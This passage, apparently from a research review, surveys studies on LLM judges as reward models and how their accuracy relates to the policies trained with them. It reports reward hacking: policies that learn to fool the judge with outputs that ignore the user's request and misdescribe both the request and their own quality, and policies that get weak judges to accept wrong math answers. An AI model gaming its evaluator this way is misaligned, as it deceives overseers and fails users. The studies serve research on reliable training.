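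The same 8B judge also did better on AIME when it compared answers in pairs than when it scored each one separately. Over all four policies, it got 148 of 240 right with pairwise comparison and 125 with separate scoring, which was barely better than majority voting (121). Xu and colleagues settled ties for the top score by majority vote, so frequent ties would explain why separate scoring and majority voting gave such similar results.

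*Reward Reasoning Model* compares accuracy and selection more directly. On pairs from MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, RRM-7B was right 70.3% of the time and RRM-32B 80.7%. When they chose among 32 answers to questions from the same tests, the chosen answer was correct 66.8% and 77.4% of the time, respectively. RRM-32B was between 10 and 11 points better on both tasks. Malik and colleagues also found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts selection well, but they call accuracy necessary and "not sufficient" for training.

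All these selection results concern correctness, because a program or answer key can check the chosen answer.

### Preference training with OpenReward

Hu and colleagues used OpenReward, their search-using judge, to choose better and worse responses from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied prompts with several responses each. They then used DPO to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on these choices and another on RM-R1's choices. The table shows the trained models' accuracy in percent.

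| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before this training | 39.0 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 45.9 |
| Trained on RM-R1's choices | 41.0 | 48.8 | 51.5 | 47.1 |
| Trained on OpenReward's choices | 43.3 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 48.0 |

OpenReward beat RM-R1 by 37 points on the pairs that Hu and colleagues built, but the model trained on OpenReward's choices was only 0.9 points better on average. The contrast is smaller on UltraFeedback, where OpenReward scored 75.2% and RM-R1 scored 68.9%, probably because many UltraFeedback prompts don't need a search.

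Even so, a better judge of facts didn't reliably produce a model with better factual recall. On TriviaQA, which tests this, the model trained with OpenReward did no better than the untrained one. The paper gives no margins of error, and differences of a point or so could come from random variation between training runs. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about training on comparisons decided by correctness, because the training pairs were general preferences, even though the three tests measure correctness.

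### Training with and without a reasoning judge

The most detailed comparison of judges as trainers, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026), concerns open-ended quality. The paper treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges on the scores, from 0 to 9, that it gave to responses to general instructions. The smaller judges then trained the policies, and the gold-standard judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new instructions.

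The training judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to give a score directly. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. If the judge gave a score of *ŝ* and the gold-standard judge gave *s*, the reward was 1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)²/81, so a score two points off still earned 0.95. Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from fewer badly formatted outputs.

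Liu and colleagues trained the policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The table shows each training judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge (100 is perfect and 0 is chance) and how the policies' gold-standard scores changed.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
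| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Also fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Never became high |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard on fixed responses didn't predict these outcomes. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but the policies trained with it ended up scoring much worse by that standard. Almost all policies eventually got close to the top score from the judge that trained them. Among judges without reasoning, training with a larger one made gold-standard scores peak higher and fall later. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its original behavior didn't prevent the fall.

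With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, gold-standard scores rose slowly until around step 700 to 1,000, then quickly. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the Llama policy's outputs and found that it had learned to mislead the judge. Every output they read failed to do what the user asked and contained text that misrepresented both the request and the quality of the response. The gold-standard judge still didn't detect the problem after they added warnings to its instructions.

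The same outputs also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares responses with a baseline model's on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. The Llama policy scored 89.6% there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, used a similar strategy and scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3 (86.8%).

The rising scores are therefore not evidence of better responses. By imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning, the smaller judges plausibly also acquired its weaknesses, so they overrated the same responses it did. The result for the 8B judge trained without imitation is consistent with this explanation, since policies trained with that judge learned to score well with it but not with the gold-standard judge. Liu and colleagues instead emphasize that access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning makes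 the training judge more effective.

Longer reasoning made the training judge harder to exploit in ways that the gold-standard judge would detect. Judges that reasoned for about 43 tokens led to more severe reward hacking than those that reasoned for about 200, and judges that reasoned for about 980 led to the highest gold-standard scores. The study doesn't show whether reasoning would protect a judge from exploitation better on a mathematics problem, where the judge could work out the answer itself.

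### Equal accuracy, different policies

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of two almost equally accurate judges. RRM-32B scored 88.5% on RewardBench 2 and Qwen3-14B scored 87.9%, and their scores on two other sets were within a point of each other. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general tasks, science, coding and instruction following.

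The judges differed more in their reasons. Gemini 3 Pro compared each judge's explanation with a reference explanation. On one set, it rated the reasons unsound for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Across several judges, accuracy correlated weakly with the trained policies' performance (0.22 to 0.38). The correlation was very strong (0.92 to 0.96) when a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons were also sound. There were few judges and their accuracies were close together, which makes a low correlation for accuracy more likely. A single collapsed policy can also change both correlations a lot.

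Lai and colleagues then trained some judges with a reward for any correct verdict and others with a reward only for correct verdicts supported by sound reasons. The table shows how the Qwen3-8B policy performed after training with each judge.

| Training judge | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 60.9 | 50.8 | 26.5 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 58.3 | 58.7 | 47.4 | 53.1 |
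| 8B, verdicts and reasons | 64.2 | 59.0 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 64.8 | 57.1 | 50.1 | 55.9 |
| 14B, verdicts and reasons | 67.2 | 60.3 | 49.4 | 60.2 |

Rewarding sound reasons mostly reduced the losses in mathematics, science and coding, but it didn't produce clear gains. The training prompts were general conversations, so there was little reason to expect gains on questions of correctness. The large improvements on Arena-Hard call for some caution, since Liu and colleagues' policies raised their scores there by misleading the judge.

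Other results on general tasks also show that a benchmark can't determine which judge to train with. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a Skywork reward model scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the large Qwen3 judge the researchers eventually chose, but models trained on the Skywork model's scores became significantly worse. In *QUBRIC* (2026), by contrast, three judges using the same rubrics produced policies of similar quality.

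### Training on questions with a correct answer

The closest test of training on correctness is *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026). Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K's school math problems. The judges saw each problem and solution, but not the answer key, and were asked whether the final answer was correct. They wrote no reasoning, and the reward was based on how strongly they favored "yes" over "no".

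The table shows results, in percent, for the 1.5B policy with four of its five judges. Accuracy on pairs is the chance that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The acceptance threshold is the score that 80% of correct solutions reached before training.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy on pairs | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training | Policy's accuracy, before and after |
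|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.7 | 56 → 98 | 61 → 43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.7 | 54 → 91 | 61 → 44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.8 | 36 → 78 | 61 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.3 | 22 → 54 | 61 → 61 |
| Answer key | – | – | 61 → 65 |

More accurate judges did less harm, but even the best one didn't clearly improve the policy. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, the average gain in accuracy did not exceed four points at any checkpoint. Training the 1.5B policy with the answer key raised its accuracy by 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems, so this policy could learn from a correct reward. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so we can learn less about judges from its results.

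The accepted mistakes were often simple. The 7B judge accepted a solution that was correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A judge that reasoned or ran code would probably have caught this error. Wang's results therefore show how a policy exploits judges that can't check its work. They may not apply to judges that can, which are the ones this kind of training most needs.

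*Reward Reasoning Model* reports that a policy steadily improved on MMLU-Pro and GPQA when it was trained on questions without answer keys, with verdicts from RRM-32B, a reasoning judge, as the reward. Both tests are scored with answer keys that the judge never saw, so misleading the judge could not have raised the scores. Training on a judge's verdicts can evidently improve correctness in some conditions, but this result doesn't show how much the judge's accuracy contributed.

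To test whether more accurate judges produce better models, researchers would have to train copies of one policy on the same hard questions, with rewards from judges that differ only in whether they reason, run code or search. They would also have to train a copy with rewards from the answer key, then score every copy on unseen questions. None of these studies makes that comparison. Xu and colleagues leave training policies with TIR-Judge to future work. One obstacle is the compute required. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training a separate policy with each judge as the strongest test, but uses a tournament among eight responses instead because that test would take several full training runs.
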